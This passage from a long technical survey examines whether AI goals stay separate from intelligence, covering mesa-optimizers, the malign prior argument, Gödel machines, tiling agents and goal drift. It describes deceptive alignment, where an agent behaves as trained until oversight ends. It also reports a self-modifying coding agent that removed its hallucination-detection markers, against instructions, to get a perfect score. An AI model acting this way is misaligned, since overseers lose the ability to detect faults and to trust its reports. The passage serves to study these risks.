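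This is why a penalty on computation time has two opposite effects. It discourages mesa-optimizers, because planning takes longer than following ready-made rules. But if training produces a mesa-optimizer anyway, the penalty favors one with a substitute goal that takes less computation to pursue.

Someone paid to pass on as many genes as possible would also have to work out why toes matter, so the extra reasoning is not a counterexample to strong orthogonality. But it shows that a bounded search for an agent with one goal may tend to produce agents with other goals that take less reasoning to pursue.

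A mesa-optimizer may even score well because it has the wrong objective and knows about the training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching corner A but wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It acts for five rounds, and the first two are training. If it goes to B in either of those two, training will change its objective to A. Going to B in the first round would therefore get it there only once, while going to A twice and then to B would get it there three times. Its best strategy is to act as if it had the right objective until training ends.

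"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this deceptive alignment and gives three conditions for it. The network's objective must extend beyond the next change to the network, the network must know roughly what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of change to end. Varied training can expose a network that just goes to red objects, but it may not expose one that recognizes the tests.

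The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues presents a theoretical argument and no experiments. They wrote that the conditions that lead to mesa-optimizers were very poorly understood, and that researchers had no precise definition of an optimizer to use in looking for them. The argument relies on a form of orthogonality, the assumption that capable programs can have many different objectives. It challenges the idea that a designer who can choose the goal of the search also chooses the goal of the program it finds.

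One of their suggested remedies, which resembles the design of MC-AIXI-CTW, is to write the planner by hand and train a separate part to predict the reward. Training scores that part on its predictions, so it can't succeed with a wrong prediction that happens to lead to good behavior. But a predictor trained only on red doors may still be wrong about blue ones.

### Agents inside the universal mixture

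Christiano has argued that programs with aims of their own may also exist in AIXI's beliefs. His argument concerns the universal prior, the weights that the universal mixture gives to programs before any evidence comes in. Mark Xu sets it out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which uses another name for the same prior. The steps are:

1. The mixture includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, take very few bits to write down but lead to complex patterns.
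2. Intelligent beings with preferences may evolve in some of these universes.
3. They may realize that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions, and that events in their own universe affect its predictions.
4. They then arrange for their universe to output correct predictions until an important decision comes up, and a false prediction at that point.

Suppose the simplest honest program for an agent's observations has 1,000 bits and the beings' program has 990. Both predict everything correctly for years. The beings' program has 1,024 times the weight of the honest one, so when it finally makes a false prediction, the agent will believe it. An honest program may be longer because it has to specify where in the universe the agent's camera is, while the beings can put their output somewhere easy to describe.

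Solomonoff's theorem limits the total expected error, but it doesn't prevent this, because a single error at the wrong moment could be disastrous for an agent. The agent's actions would serve someone else's goal even though its utility function was intact.

The blog post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the universal prior is uncomputable. Beings inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who does, so it isn't clear how they could find out which of its predictions matter. A commenter replied that understanding a calculation often takes much less computing power than carrying it out. For example, adding up the first trillion whole numbers one by one takes a trillion steps, but a formula gives the total in three. This shows that a shortcut could exist, but not that one does exist for a mixture of all programs, many of which nobody can predict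 without running them.

Limiting computation time is a more practical defense. A program that simulates a universe until intelligent life evolves would need an enormous number of steps, so Hutter's mixture of short and fast environments would exclude it, and a speed prior would make it very unlikely. If the prior halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles, a program that takes 10^40 times as long as another is penalized as much as if it were 133 bits longer.

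The same penalty applies to true theories that are slow to compute, so an exact simulation of our universe would also lose its weight, and the agent would have to rely on fast approximations. AIXItl lacks this defense because it limits the running time of its candidate programs but rates them by the full universal mixture. MC-AIXI-CTW is safe because a context tree with a memory of 96 bits is too small to simulate a civilization. The argument is therefore a real concern about AIXI as an ideal, but it depends on several untested steps and gives little reason to worry about the approximation that people have actually run.

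### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine replaces its own code instead of choosing among separate programs. It starts with a proof searcher and a program for acting in the world, such as an ordinary learning algorithm. *Gödel Machines* includes axioms about the resources that computation uses and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The utility function *u* can be any function the designer can write in the formal language.

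The searcher tests short programs that generate proofs, and divides the time among them much as Levin search does. It looks for a new program and a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new program at time } t) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

As soon as it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of this inequality covers whatever the present code would do later, including any better rewrite it might find. Suppose a rewrite would bring a utility of 10, but searching a little longer would lead to one that brings 15, after subtracting any utility lost during the search. The inequality is then false, so the machine will not prove it if its axioms are sound. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent. Here "globally optimal" means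 optimal compared with continuing the search, so the rewrite may not be the best program that could exist.

A Gödel machine could start with AIXItl and then replace it. In Schmidhuber's example, the agent does best by pressing a lever repeatedly. Suppose its life lasts a million cycles, AIXItl's setup takes 900,000 of them, and each press earns a reward of 1. If the machine's proof searcher proves after 1,000 cycles that pressing the lever is better, the machine abandons the setup and earns 999,000 instead of at most 100,000.

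Requiring a proof is much stricter than relying on an observed score. A program that behaved well in tests and then pursued another goal would bring less utility over the machine's life, so no sound proof could justify switching to it unless it was still better than the present code. A designer can also easily replace the goal before the machine starts, because *u* is one of the axioms. However, the machine's ability to improve itself depends on the goal. Schmidhuber notes that for some utility functions and environments, the machine can never prove that any rewrite is useful. In those cases, it can still be given the goal, but it would keep its original code forever. Even for other goals, a machine with limited resources can't use improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

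### Löb's theorem and self-trust

A more general difficulty arises if the new program also relies on proofs. Suppose an agent controls a drawbridge and moves it only after proving that the move is safe. It considers handing control to a faster agent with the same rule and axioms. The original agent can't check all the new agent's proofs in advance, because the reason for building a faster agent is to avoid that work. It therefore needs a general principle that any action the new agent proves safe is safe.

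Löb's theorem, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains it, rules this out. If a proof system can prove "if I can prove *φ*, then *φ* is true", it can already prove *φ*. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including both "the bridge is safe to move" and "the bridge is not safe to move". So a consistent agent can't approve a successor on the grounds that its own kind of proof is reliable.

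One way around this is to let the first agent use stronger axioms. If $T_0$ is the ordinary axioms and $T_1$ adds the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true, an agent that uses $T_1$ can trust one that uses $T_0$. $T_2$ and $T_3$ are built the same way, each from the theory before it. An agent that starts with $T_3$ can then have a line of successors that use $T_2$, $T_1$ and $T_0$, but the one that uses $T_0$ can't approve another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls this need for weaker and weaker theories the Löbian obstacle.

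The obstacle affects only some of a Gödel machine's rewrites. Replacing AIXItl with a program that presses a lever requires no trust in future proofs, because the new program makes none. Schmidhuber also expects that the benefit of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast may be easy to prove. This seems less certain, because finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is good, and the machine has trouble proving this about its own system.

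### Agents that can approve their successors

An agent design tiles if an agent can build a successor of the same kind, which can build another, and so on, like identical tiles on a floor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two ways to construct an endless line of agents, each able to justify activating the next, without any of them falling below a chosen strength of proof. It also describes a more cautious option, in which the successor may think but not act, or the machine may rewrite only certain parts of its code. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based agents can tile in environments with a certain causal structure.

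The tiling designs of early 2017 that Yudkowsky cites in his challenge to critics could also handle uncertainty about logical facts, such as whether a long calculation will give an even number. They work with any utility function, and nothing in them suggests that any agent able to examine its own goals would be driven towards one particular goal. AIXI leaves that possibility open because it can't rewrite itself.

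Their doubly exponential computing time still makes them far from practical. If a statement of size *n* took exactly $2^{2^n}$ steps, a machine running 10^18 steps a second would need about 4 billionths of a second for size 5, 18 seconds for size 6 and 11 trillion years for size 7. The results therefore show that self-trust is compatible with any utility function, but not that an agent could achieve it with realistic computing resources.

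Agents that use probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such agents in the same way, though he did not prove that they tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for others to join research on tiling, says the work is still far from offering advice that isn't obvious.

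### Christiano's reservation

Yudkowsky also argues informally that goals will be stable. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he doesn't want people to be killed. Likewise, an agent that wants paperclips would refuse a rewrite that made it want something else, because it would then make fewer paperclips. The argument works equally well for any goal of this kind.

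The pill example assumes that the agent knows what the pill does. A bounded agent may be unable to tell, and in such cases Christiano's reservation applies, that perhaps only some goals can remain stable in bounded agents. Yudkowsky reports this reservation with the caveat "if we're quoting him correctly" and notes that it is not Christiano's main hypothesis. If only goals about sense data were stable, that might rule out the goals that are good for people.

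Suppose an agent occasionally replaces its model of the world with a better one. If it wants a sensor to show a high number, it can test each new model against recorded readings and reject any that gets them wrong. If it wants real diamonds, it also has to check that whatever the new model treats as "diamonds" still refers to diamonds, and it may not be able to tell from any reading. If each replacement independently had a 99% chance of preserving the meaning, the goal would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 replacements and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

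These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that such errors are unavoidable. An agent that knew about the risk could keep its old model for comparison or replace it less often. But these precautions use resources that an agent with a goal about its sensor could spend on pursuing that goal. Unlike the difficulty of planning, a special difficulty in keeping a goal would count against strong orthogonality. Christiano's reservation is one of the more serious objections to the strong claim, though the difficulty is only a possibility.

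### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement of proof because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are improvements. Their system instead tries each change and measures the result. It modifies coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agents rewrite only this code, not the language model.

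The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Let the parent examine the records of its own test performance, propose a new feature, and add it to a copy of its code.
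3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and test it on more if it does well.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included editing files more precisely and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

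Both main parts of the design helped. When Zhang and colleagues kept the modifying agent fixed, progress soon slowed. Progress also suffered when they dropped the archive and always modified the latest agent, because one bad change made later improvements harder. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. The original Gödel machine could accept such a change only with a proof that it would help later.

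The gains carried over to a different language model and a different set of tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. This is good evidence that the changes made the agents better at coding in general. It is weaker evidence about other goals, because the design relies on a special feature of coding, that getting better at it also makes an agent better at rewriting itself.

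### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also gave the system a different goal. Instead of using a tool to run a test, their language model sometimes wrote out a fake command and a fake report that the test had passed. They wanted agents that would prevent this.

To measure success, they had the agent's code attach special markers to every real use of a tool. If the markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks. The agents couldn't see the functions that checked for the markers.

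After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, such as removing invented tool use from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers from the code, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the test could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the measure in this way more often when they could see the checking functions.

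Proofs alone would not have solved this problem. Removing the markers raises the score, so a Gödel machine with the score as its utility function could have proved the change useful and made it. To prevent this, the designer would need a utility function that described genuine tool use. The selection process produced the high score it rewarded, but the score was a poor measure of what the designers wanted. The case therefore does not show that the agent had a hidden objective of its own, as in Hubinger and colleagues' argument.

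Later systems have changed what they select for and what they may rewrite. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), scores an agent partly by the success of its descendants. This is closer to the original Gödel machine, which also accounts for the effects of later rewrites. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

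*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a filter that is stricter than a raw score but doesn't require a proof of benefit. The filter accepts a modification only with a statistical certificate, and all the certificates draw on one fixed allowance for errors. Without a shared allowance, a system that tried 80 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, would accept about four of them. Such certificates can protect against changes that pass by luck, but the agent that removed the markers would have scored higher in every repetition of the test.

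## Arguments that a bounded mind cannot keep its goal separate

A search for good programs can return one with the wrong goal. Some writers raise a more general difficulty. AIXI's goal is a separate part of its formula, but they argue that the goal of a capable mind with limited resources depends on what the mind knows and how it plans.

To refute strong orthogonality, such an argument must show that an agent that wants paperclips faces a difficulty that an equally well-informed agent paid to make them does not.

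### The price of a replaceable goal

An agent with a fully replaceable goal has three parts. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function scores them, and a planner looks for the plan with the best score. Millidge accepts in *orthogonality is expensive* that such a design can work, but argues that few efficient agents will have it:

1. Planning every decision from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation.
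2. An agent can avoid most of this by storing the results of planning as a ready-made policy, but a policy for one goal may be very bad for another.
3. An agent can also save resources by learning only what matters for its current goal, but it can't recover the information it ignored.
4. Therefore, an efficient agent for one goal, or a few similar ones, will usually lack runtime orthogonality.

Suppose a robot works in a building with 1,000 rooms, each with four exits, and its goal is to reach a particular room. It can store the best exit from each room using 2 bits per room. A map takes more space because it needs about 10 bits for each of the 4,000 exits to record where that exit leads.

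| What the robot stores | Goals it can take | Storage | Work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best exit from each room | One destination | 2,000 bits | 1 lookup |
| Best exit from each room for every destination | 1,000 destinations | 2 million bits | 1 lookup |
| A map | 1,000 destinations | 40,000 bits, plus a planner | Up to 4,000 lookups |
| A map and 50 facts about each room, at 8 bits each | Also goals such as "go to the warmest room" | 440,000 bits, plus a planner | Up to about 5,000 lookups |

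The most flexible robot needs 220 times as much storage as the specialist and does thousands of times as much work per decision. If the specialist never recorded the temperatures, it would have to explore the building again to find the warmest room, however much planning it did.

Some compromises use fewer resources. For example, a robot could keep the map and use it to calculate a new table of exits whenever its destination changed. It would need 42,000 bits and a few thousand steps for each change of goal, but only one lookup per decision. This works because the building is small, but a robot could not recalculate the whole table in a world with 10^20 states.

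Millidge describes full flexibility as one end of a trade-off curve, with different designs at different points along it. He thinks the slope of this curve could determine whether the future contains a few very general systems or a great many specialists. One reader of his essay suggests that foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, fall somewhere in between. They may be able to pursue any goal that would be plausible in their training data, which includes most goals a person might have. That is far fewer than all possible goals, but far more than the specialist robot can pursue.

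The main reply, which Millidge accepts, is that this argument leaves design-time orthogonality intact. A manufacturer could build 1,000 specialists, one per destination, each needing at most 2,000 bits for its table.

The argument even gives some support to strong orthogonality. A robot for hire must be able to go to any room it is told to, so it needs a map or a very large table, while a robot that only ever wants to go to room 7 needs neither. The agent that works for pay is therefore the one that needs extra resources to be flexible. The argument would count against strong orthogonality if specialists for some goals could not do without these resources and did worse than a hired agent, but nothing in Millidge's essay suggests this.

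### Values that depend on changing concepts

Even a specialist needs a way to describe what it wants. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) argues that an agent's values depend on its description of the world and change as that description improves. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, that all agents' goals converge as intelligence grows.

Taylor also objects to arguments that begin with an ideal agent. In a complex environment, no real machine can calculate expected utility exactly, so an argument that assumes it can has assumed extremely high intelligence from the start. This applies to the argument from AIXI. Her main argument about concepts is:

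1. A utility function scores things that an agent's concepts pick out, such as paperclips or people.
2. As an agent becomes more intelligent, it replaces its concepts with more realistic ones.
3. Nobody knows a satisfactory general way to transfer an old utility function to new concepts.
4. Therefore, an agent's values tend to change with its intelligence.

Some changes of concept are harmless. Suppose an agent wants to save as many fish as possible and learns that fish are made of cells. Its new description of fish is more detailed but still refers to the same animals, so the agent can count them as before.

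Suppose that the agent has always counted whales as fish, and learns that they are mammals. One of its two plans would save 100 fish, and the other would save 60 fish and 50 whales. If "fish" means everything the agent used to call a fish, the second plan is better, by 110 to 100. If it means the biological group that most of those animals belong to, the first plan is better, by 100 to 60. Learning more about whales won't settle which meaning the agent should use.

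A commenter on Taylor's essay suggests that a general method for moving values between any two sets of concepts might still exist, and that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence against it. Taylor replies that changes in physics have been more like the whale example, because new theories did more than add detail to old ones. An agent could look for the translation that distorts its old concepts least, but it would first have to choose a measure of distortion. She considers this choice "more of a preference than a thing rationality applies to", but says she would change her mind on this argument if someone found a satisfactory method.

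An orthogonalist can reply that a goal needs only one suitable design. The designer of the fish-saving agent could have it keep its first model and save whatever that model would have classified as a fish. This might be clumsy, and the old model might not clearly classify unfamiliar kinds of animals. But it would settle the question about whales without making the agent worse at planning.

A paid agent can also have this problem. If an employer offers money for each fish without defining the word, the employee has to guess whether whales count. Taylor suggests imagining that the aliens in Yudkowsky's paperclip example pay only in the far future, perhaps in another universe, because such a payment is more like a final goal. This weakens her case, because an employee who gets no feedback has to translate the offer in the same way.

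The employee is trying to answer a factual question, which is whether the employer will pay for whales. For an agent with its own goal, there may be no fact that makes one translation correct. The agent can pick either translation and carry on if both count as keeping the goal, but if neither does, it has lost its original goal in a way that the employee has not. To refute strong orthogonality, Taylor would have to show that some achievable goals are lost in this way in every efficient design.

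### Shared code and shared behavior

Taylor also understands strong orthogonality as a claim about the length of an agent's code:

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest code and *c* is a constant. She argues that this fails because a goal can reuse concepts that the agent already needs for thinking. Suppose an agent has a 500-bit concept of a symmetrical shape. The goal of making symmetrical shapes might then add only 20 bits, while a goal that requires a new 500-bit concept adds 520.

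But reuse can only make the code shorter than the planner and goal would be if written separately. As long as the agent's planner can work with a separately written goal, no goal adds more than the length of its own description plus the constant. Strong orthogonality only rules out any length beyond that, so it is compatible with shorter code. The shorter length still matters for predicting which agents people will build, since a search that strongly favors short programs is much more likely to find the agent that makes symmetrical shapes. Taylor is mainly interested in such predictions.

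She also argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behavior. For example, one agent thinks rain has a probability of 1/2. With an umbrella, its utility is 6 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. Without one, its utility is 0 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. The expected utility is 5 with the umbrella and 4 without, so the agent takes it. A second agent thinks rain has a probability of 2/3 but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. Its expected utility is about 3.3 with the umbrella and 2.7 without, so it takes the umbrella too. The two agents will keep making the same choices even after they read the same weather reports.

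An observer therefore can't always distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values by its behavior. Taylor infers that if beliefs are not independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either, though she considers this one of her weaker arguments. A designer can still write beliefs and values as separate parts.

She also points to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover settles the bets. If no proof can settle a statement, its probability can end up at almost any value consistent with the others, but it tends to change as the market develops. If some of the statements were about utility, the agent's judgments of what was good would change too.

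However, an estimate can change while the goal stays the same. For example, an agent might want a lamp to be on only if a certain distant digit of π is even. As it calculates the digit, it may change its mind about whether the lamp should be on without changing its goal. A commenter on Taylor's essay adds that if the best action depends on a statement that nobody can prove or disprove, the difficulty comes from the goal itself. Strong orthogonality already allows for this kind of difficulty.

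Taylor guesses "very intuitively and roughly" that values and intelligence are 3 degrees from moving together completely, while one commenter guesses 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it is unclear what such a number would measure, so neither guess helps much in estimating how far a bounded agent's goal would change.

### A computing penalty for simple goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a post that draws on Taylor's essay, argues that it takes resources to maintain a goal as an agent's concepts change. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is logically possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But the maximizer would have to keep a clear concept of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed completely. Each time it evaluated a plan, it would have to translate between its best description of the world and an everyday idea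 of bent wire. An agent whose goal was closer to that description could use the computing time for something else.

The post gives no estimate of this penalty. Suppose the agent needs 10^12 steps to simulate one possible future. The penalty is 0.1% if counting the paperclips in that future takes 10^9 steps, and 100% if it takes 10^12. The penalty need not grow each time the agent's concepts change, because the agent can write a new method for recognizing paperclips instead of going through all the earlier translations. But errors could still build up from one method to the next.

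A penalty that applied equally to all goals would favor none of them. Diamonds, bridges and happy people are everyday concepts too. The post suggests that an agent might do better to value intelligence itself, but intelligence isn't a quantity in fundamental physics either, so an agent that wanted more of it would also need a way to recognize it. Goals about a sensor reading may be a real exception, because the agent can always check the number. This is close to the reservation Yudkowsky attributes to Christiano.

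The penalty also applies to paid work, since a company that sells paperclips has to recognize them whatever its managers believe about physics. The post's argument would count against strong orthogonality if wanting paperclips required more translation than selling them, but the argument is about the concept of a paperclip, which both wanting and selling them require.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adds that the agent must go on wanting paperclips even after it learns that it acquired this goal by accident. Yudkowsky has a good answer, which is that a paperclip maximizer only has to ask factual questions, such as how many paperclips will result if it runs a certain piece of code. It never asks whether its goal is justified. Learning where the goal came from may not change the answer to any of its questions, so it may need no extra computation to keep wanting paperclips.

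The post also describes evidence that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in concepts, or self-modifying systems protecting whatever goals they started with.

### Goals that outlive their purpose

An agent can also keep its original goal and stop acting on it. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system in this position has limited processing power, has to respond in real time, and can meet problems that nobody anticipated. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that its goals will drift:

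1. An agent can achieve a complex goal only through simpler goals, which it derives from its beliefs about what leads to what.
2. Its knowledge is limited, so some of these beliefs will be wrong or out of date.
3. Its resources are limited, so it can't always remember why it adopted each derived goal or check whether the goal still helps.
4. Therefore, a derived goal can continue after it has stopped serving the original one, and may even work against it.

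Wang calls this goal alienation and considers it inevitable in any truly intelligent system. He also thinks it does a lot of good. People now enjoy games and music for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served. Keeping a derived goal after its parent goal is gone can also be efficient, because it may serve another goal later.

Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, describe how this works in NARS, Wang's reasoning system. NARS has no overall utility function. Instead, it gives each possible goal a desire-value, which summarizes the evidence that achieving the goal would be good. If *w* is the total amount of evidence and *w*⁺ is the favorable part, the desire-value consists of

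$$\text{frequency} = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

Suppose a household robot has to keep a house warm and derives the goal of stacking firewood in the hall. If 9 out of 10 pieces of evidence favor this goal, its frequency is 0.9 and its confidence is about 0.91. Then the owners install electric heating, and the wood is only in the way. Suppose for simplicity that the robot pursues any goal with a frequency of at least 0.6. After five bad experiences, the frequency is 9/15, or 0.6, so the robot continues to stack wood. It stops after the sixth, but only because the wood has caused trouble, not because it remembers that the wood was for heating the house.

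A designer could allow only derived goals that the system can prove consistent with the original ones. Wang answers that such a system would have no intelligence and would be like an ordinary computer, which does only what people literally tell it.

AIXI avoids the problem because its unlimited resources let it reconsider every possible future in each cycle, so it never has to rely on a derived goal. Another chapter of *A General Theory of Intelligence* argues that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily approach an unlimited one as its resources grow. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), Wang adds that minor revisions of the traditional models can't produce a suitable theory for limited systems.

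Legg and Hutter had rejected resource limits as part of the definition of intelligence. According to Wang's book, they argued that a rat with human problem-solving abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. This is partly a dispute about the word "intelligence", but under either definition Wang is right that a proof about an agent with unlimited resources may not apply to one that has to take shortcuts.

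But not every bounded agent relies on derived goals. MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures again in each cycle and compares actions by predicted reward, so it has no list of old subgoals that could replace its original goal. Wang could reply that it isn't intelligent in his sense, since it depends on a designer to choose its memory, horizon and input format. It is also a weak agent, and a more capable one might need subgoals for long plans. Still, MC-AIXI-CTW shows that resource limits alone don't cause goal drift.

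A bounded agent can also protect its original goal. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, accepted that derived goals would change with experience, but replied that an advanced agent would still have reason to preserve its final goals. He compared this to Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström describe a possible exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020), where an agent changes its own utility function. They consider this a violation of strong orthogonality.

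An agent that wants to preserve a goal may still fail if it can't tell that it is drifting. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang says that a system with limited resources can't keep a complete record of how it derived its goals. But simple records would take little space. Storing a 20-bit link from each of a million derived goals to its parent would take 2.5 megabytes. Checking whether all those goals still help would require far more computation, but the agent could check only the ones that use the most resources.

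Wang's view is compatible with design-time orthogonality. He told Muehlhauser that "any goals can be implanted initially" and that very different goals can develop from the same starting point through different experiences. He therefore thinks that an AI's education matters more than its initial goals. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defense of the orthogonality thesis, recommends defining intelligence much as Wang does, as the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources.

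The drift he describes doesn't depend on the original goal. An agent that wants paperclips may start to value wire for its own sake, and so may an agent that makes paperclips for money. For drift to count against strong orthogonality, the agent that wants paperclips would have to drift more than the paid one, given the same information. Slow feedback could make some goals harder to keep than others. A robot that wants a warm house can check a thermometer, while one that wants a healthy forest in a hundred years may not discover for decades that its derived goals are doing harm. But a robot that gets paid for the forest after a hundred years would face the same delay.

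## Experiments with agents that are given a new reward at run time

Researchers can test runtime orthogonality by letting an agent learn about its world without any reward, then giving it a reward function and measuring how well it does. The MC-AIXI-CTW experiments did not test this, because the agent learned each reward rule from scratch in a separate run. Other agents have been tested this way, and for small enough worlds there is a proof that one period of exploration can prepare an agent for any reward function.

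### One exploration for every reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides an agent's work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes without reward and records which state follows each action. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from its records alone. The reward can depend on the state, the action and the step, and an opponent may choose it after seeing the records.

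The agent must therefore visit every state that could matter for some reward. Jin and colleagues' algorithm does this in four steps:

1. For each state and each step of an episode, pretend that being in that state at that step earns 1, and use an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. Follow policies picked at random from this collection and record what happens.
3. Estimate the probability of every transition from the records.
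4. When a reward function arrives, plan with these estimates.

Some states are almost impossible to reach. Jin and colleagues give an example of a state that even the best policy reaches with probability one in a million. The agent can ignore it, because it adds almost nothing to the expected reward of any policy.

Suppose the world has *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode. To come within ε of the best expected reward for every reward function at once, the algorithm needs a number of episodes of the order of

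$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

if ε is small, leaving out logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove that every such algorithm needs at least about *S*²*AH*²/ε² episodes. An agent that knows its one reward function in advance needs only about *SAH*²/ε². Accepting any reward therefore multiplies the necessary experience by *S*.

With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and an ε of 0.1, an agent needs about 4 million episodes to prepare for one known reward and at least 400 million to prepare for all possible rewards, ignoring constant factors. An algorithm that matched this lower limit would need no more experience than 100 separate agents combined, each trained for a different goal.

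An agent needs much less exploration to prepare for a long list of goals than for all possible goals. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports a bound for *N* reward functions that grows with the number of states, *S*, instead of *S*², and with the logarithm of *N*. Going from 10 goals to 1,000 would only triple that bound.

For a small world, this proves runtime orthogonality. But the number of episodes needed depends on the number of states, and most worlds have too many states to list. The earlier building with 40 doors has about 10^12 states, so *S*² is about 10^24. Running that many episodes at a billion per second would take 38 million years.

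*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) avoids the list by describing states with *d* features. For this approach, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* reports a bound of order *d*³*H*⁶/ε², which doesn't contain *S*. However, the features have to capture how the world works and what the reward depends on, so someone has to choose good features before the goal is known.

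### Successor features

Even with perfect records, the agent must plan again for each new reward. Successor features, an idea that grew out of work by Peter Dayan in 1993, move most of this work to the time before the reward arrives. The designer chooses some features *φ*, and the agent learns how much of each feature it can expect in the future if it takes an action and then follows a certain policy *π*:

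$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\Bigr]$$

The discount *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later events count less. If the reward is a sum of the features weighted by *w*, the expected total reward is *w* · *ψ*.

For example, suppose a delivery robot tracks two features, parcels delivered and energy used. It has learned a long round with expected totals of 10 parcels and 8 units of energy, and a short round with expected totals of 6 and 2. If the reward is 1 for each parcel, with a penalty of 0.5 for each unit of energy, the long round is worth 6 and the short one 5. If the penalty rises to 1, the long round is worth 2 and the short one 4. The robot can then switch to the short round without learning or planning anything new.

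The agent can also do better than any of its stored policies by taking, in each state, the action that scores highest under any of them. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) calls this generalized policy improvement.

But the robot can't be given the goal of delivering a parcel to a particular address, because neither feature records addresses. Touati and Ollivier point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) that an agent would need a feature for every state to be able to reach any chosen state.

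### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier's solution is to let the agent learn the features too. Their method trains two neural networks, each of which outputs *d* numbers. The forward network *F* summarizes where the agent will go from a state, and the backward network *B* summarizes how a state can be reached. Another list of *d* numbers, *z*, labels a policy. Training adjusts the networks so that

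$$F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s') \approx \frac{\text{expected discounted visits to } s'}{\text{frequency of } s' \text{ in the training data}}$$

for an agent that starts in state *s*, takes action *a* and then follows policy *z*. That policy always takes the action with the highest value of *F*(*s*,*a*,*z*) · *z*. During training, the computer picks many values of *z* at random and uses no rewards.

When a reward function *r* arrives, the agent turns it into a vector by averaging over states from the training data:

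$$z_r = \text{average of } r(s')\,B(s')$$

The agent then follows policy $z_r$. *F* · $z_r$ equals the total reward the agent can expect, because it adds up each state's reward multiplied by the expected visits to that state. In every state, the policy takes the action with the highest total, so it is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that this holds for every bounded reward function if the training is perfect, and that small training errors cause proportionally small losses.

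The experiments used mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pac-Man, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen. Success rose with *d*, and with the best setting the forward-backward agent matched one trained specifically to reach goals. After training, it could also be given goals that the other agent could not, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places, or going to the nearer of two targets.

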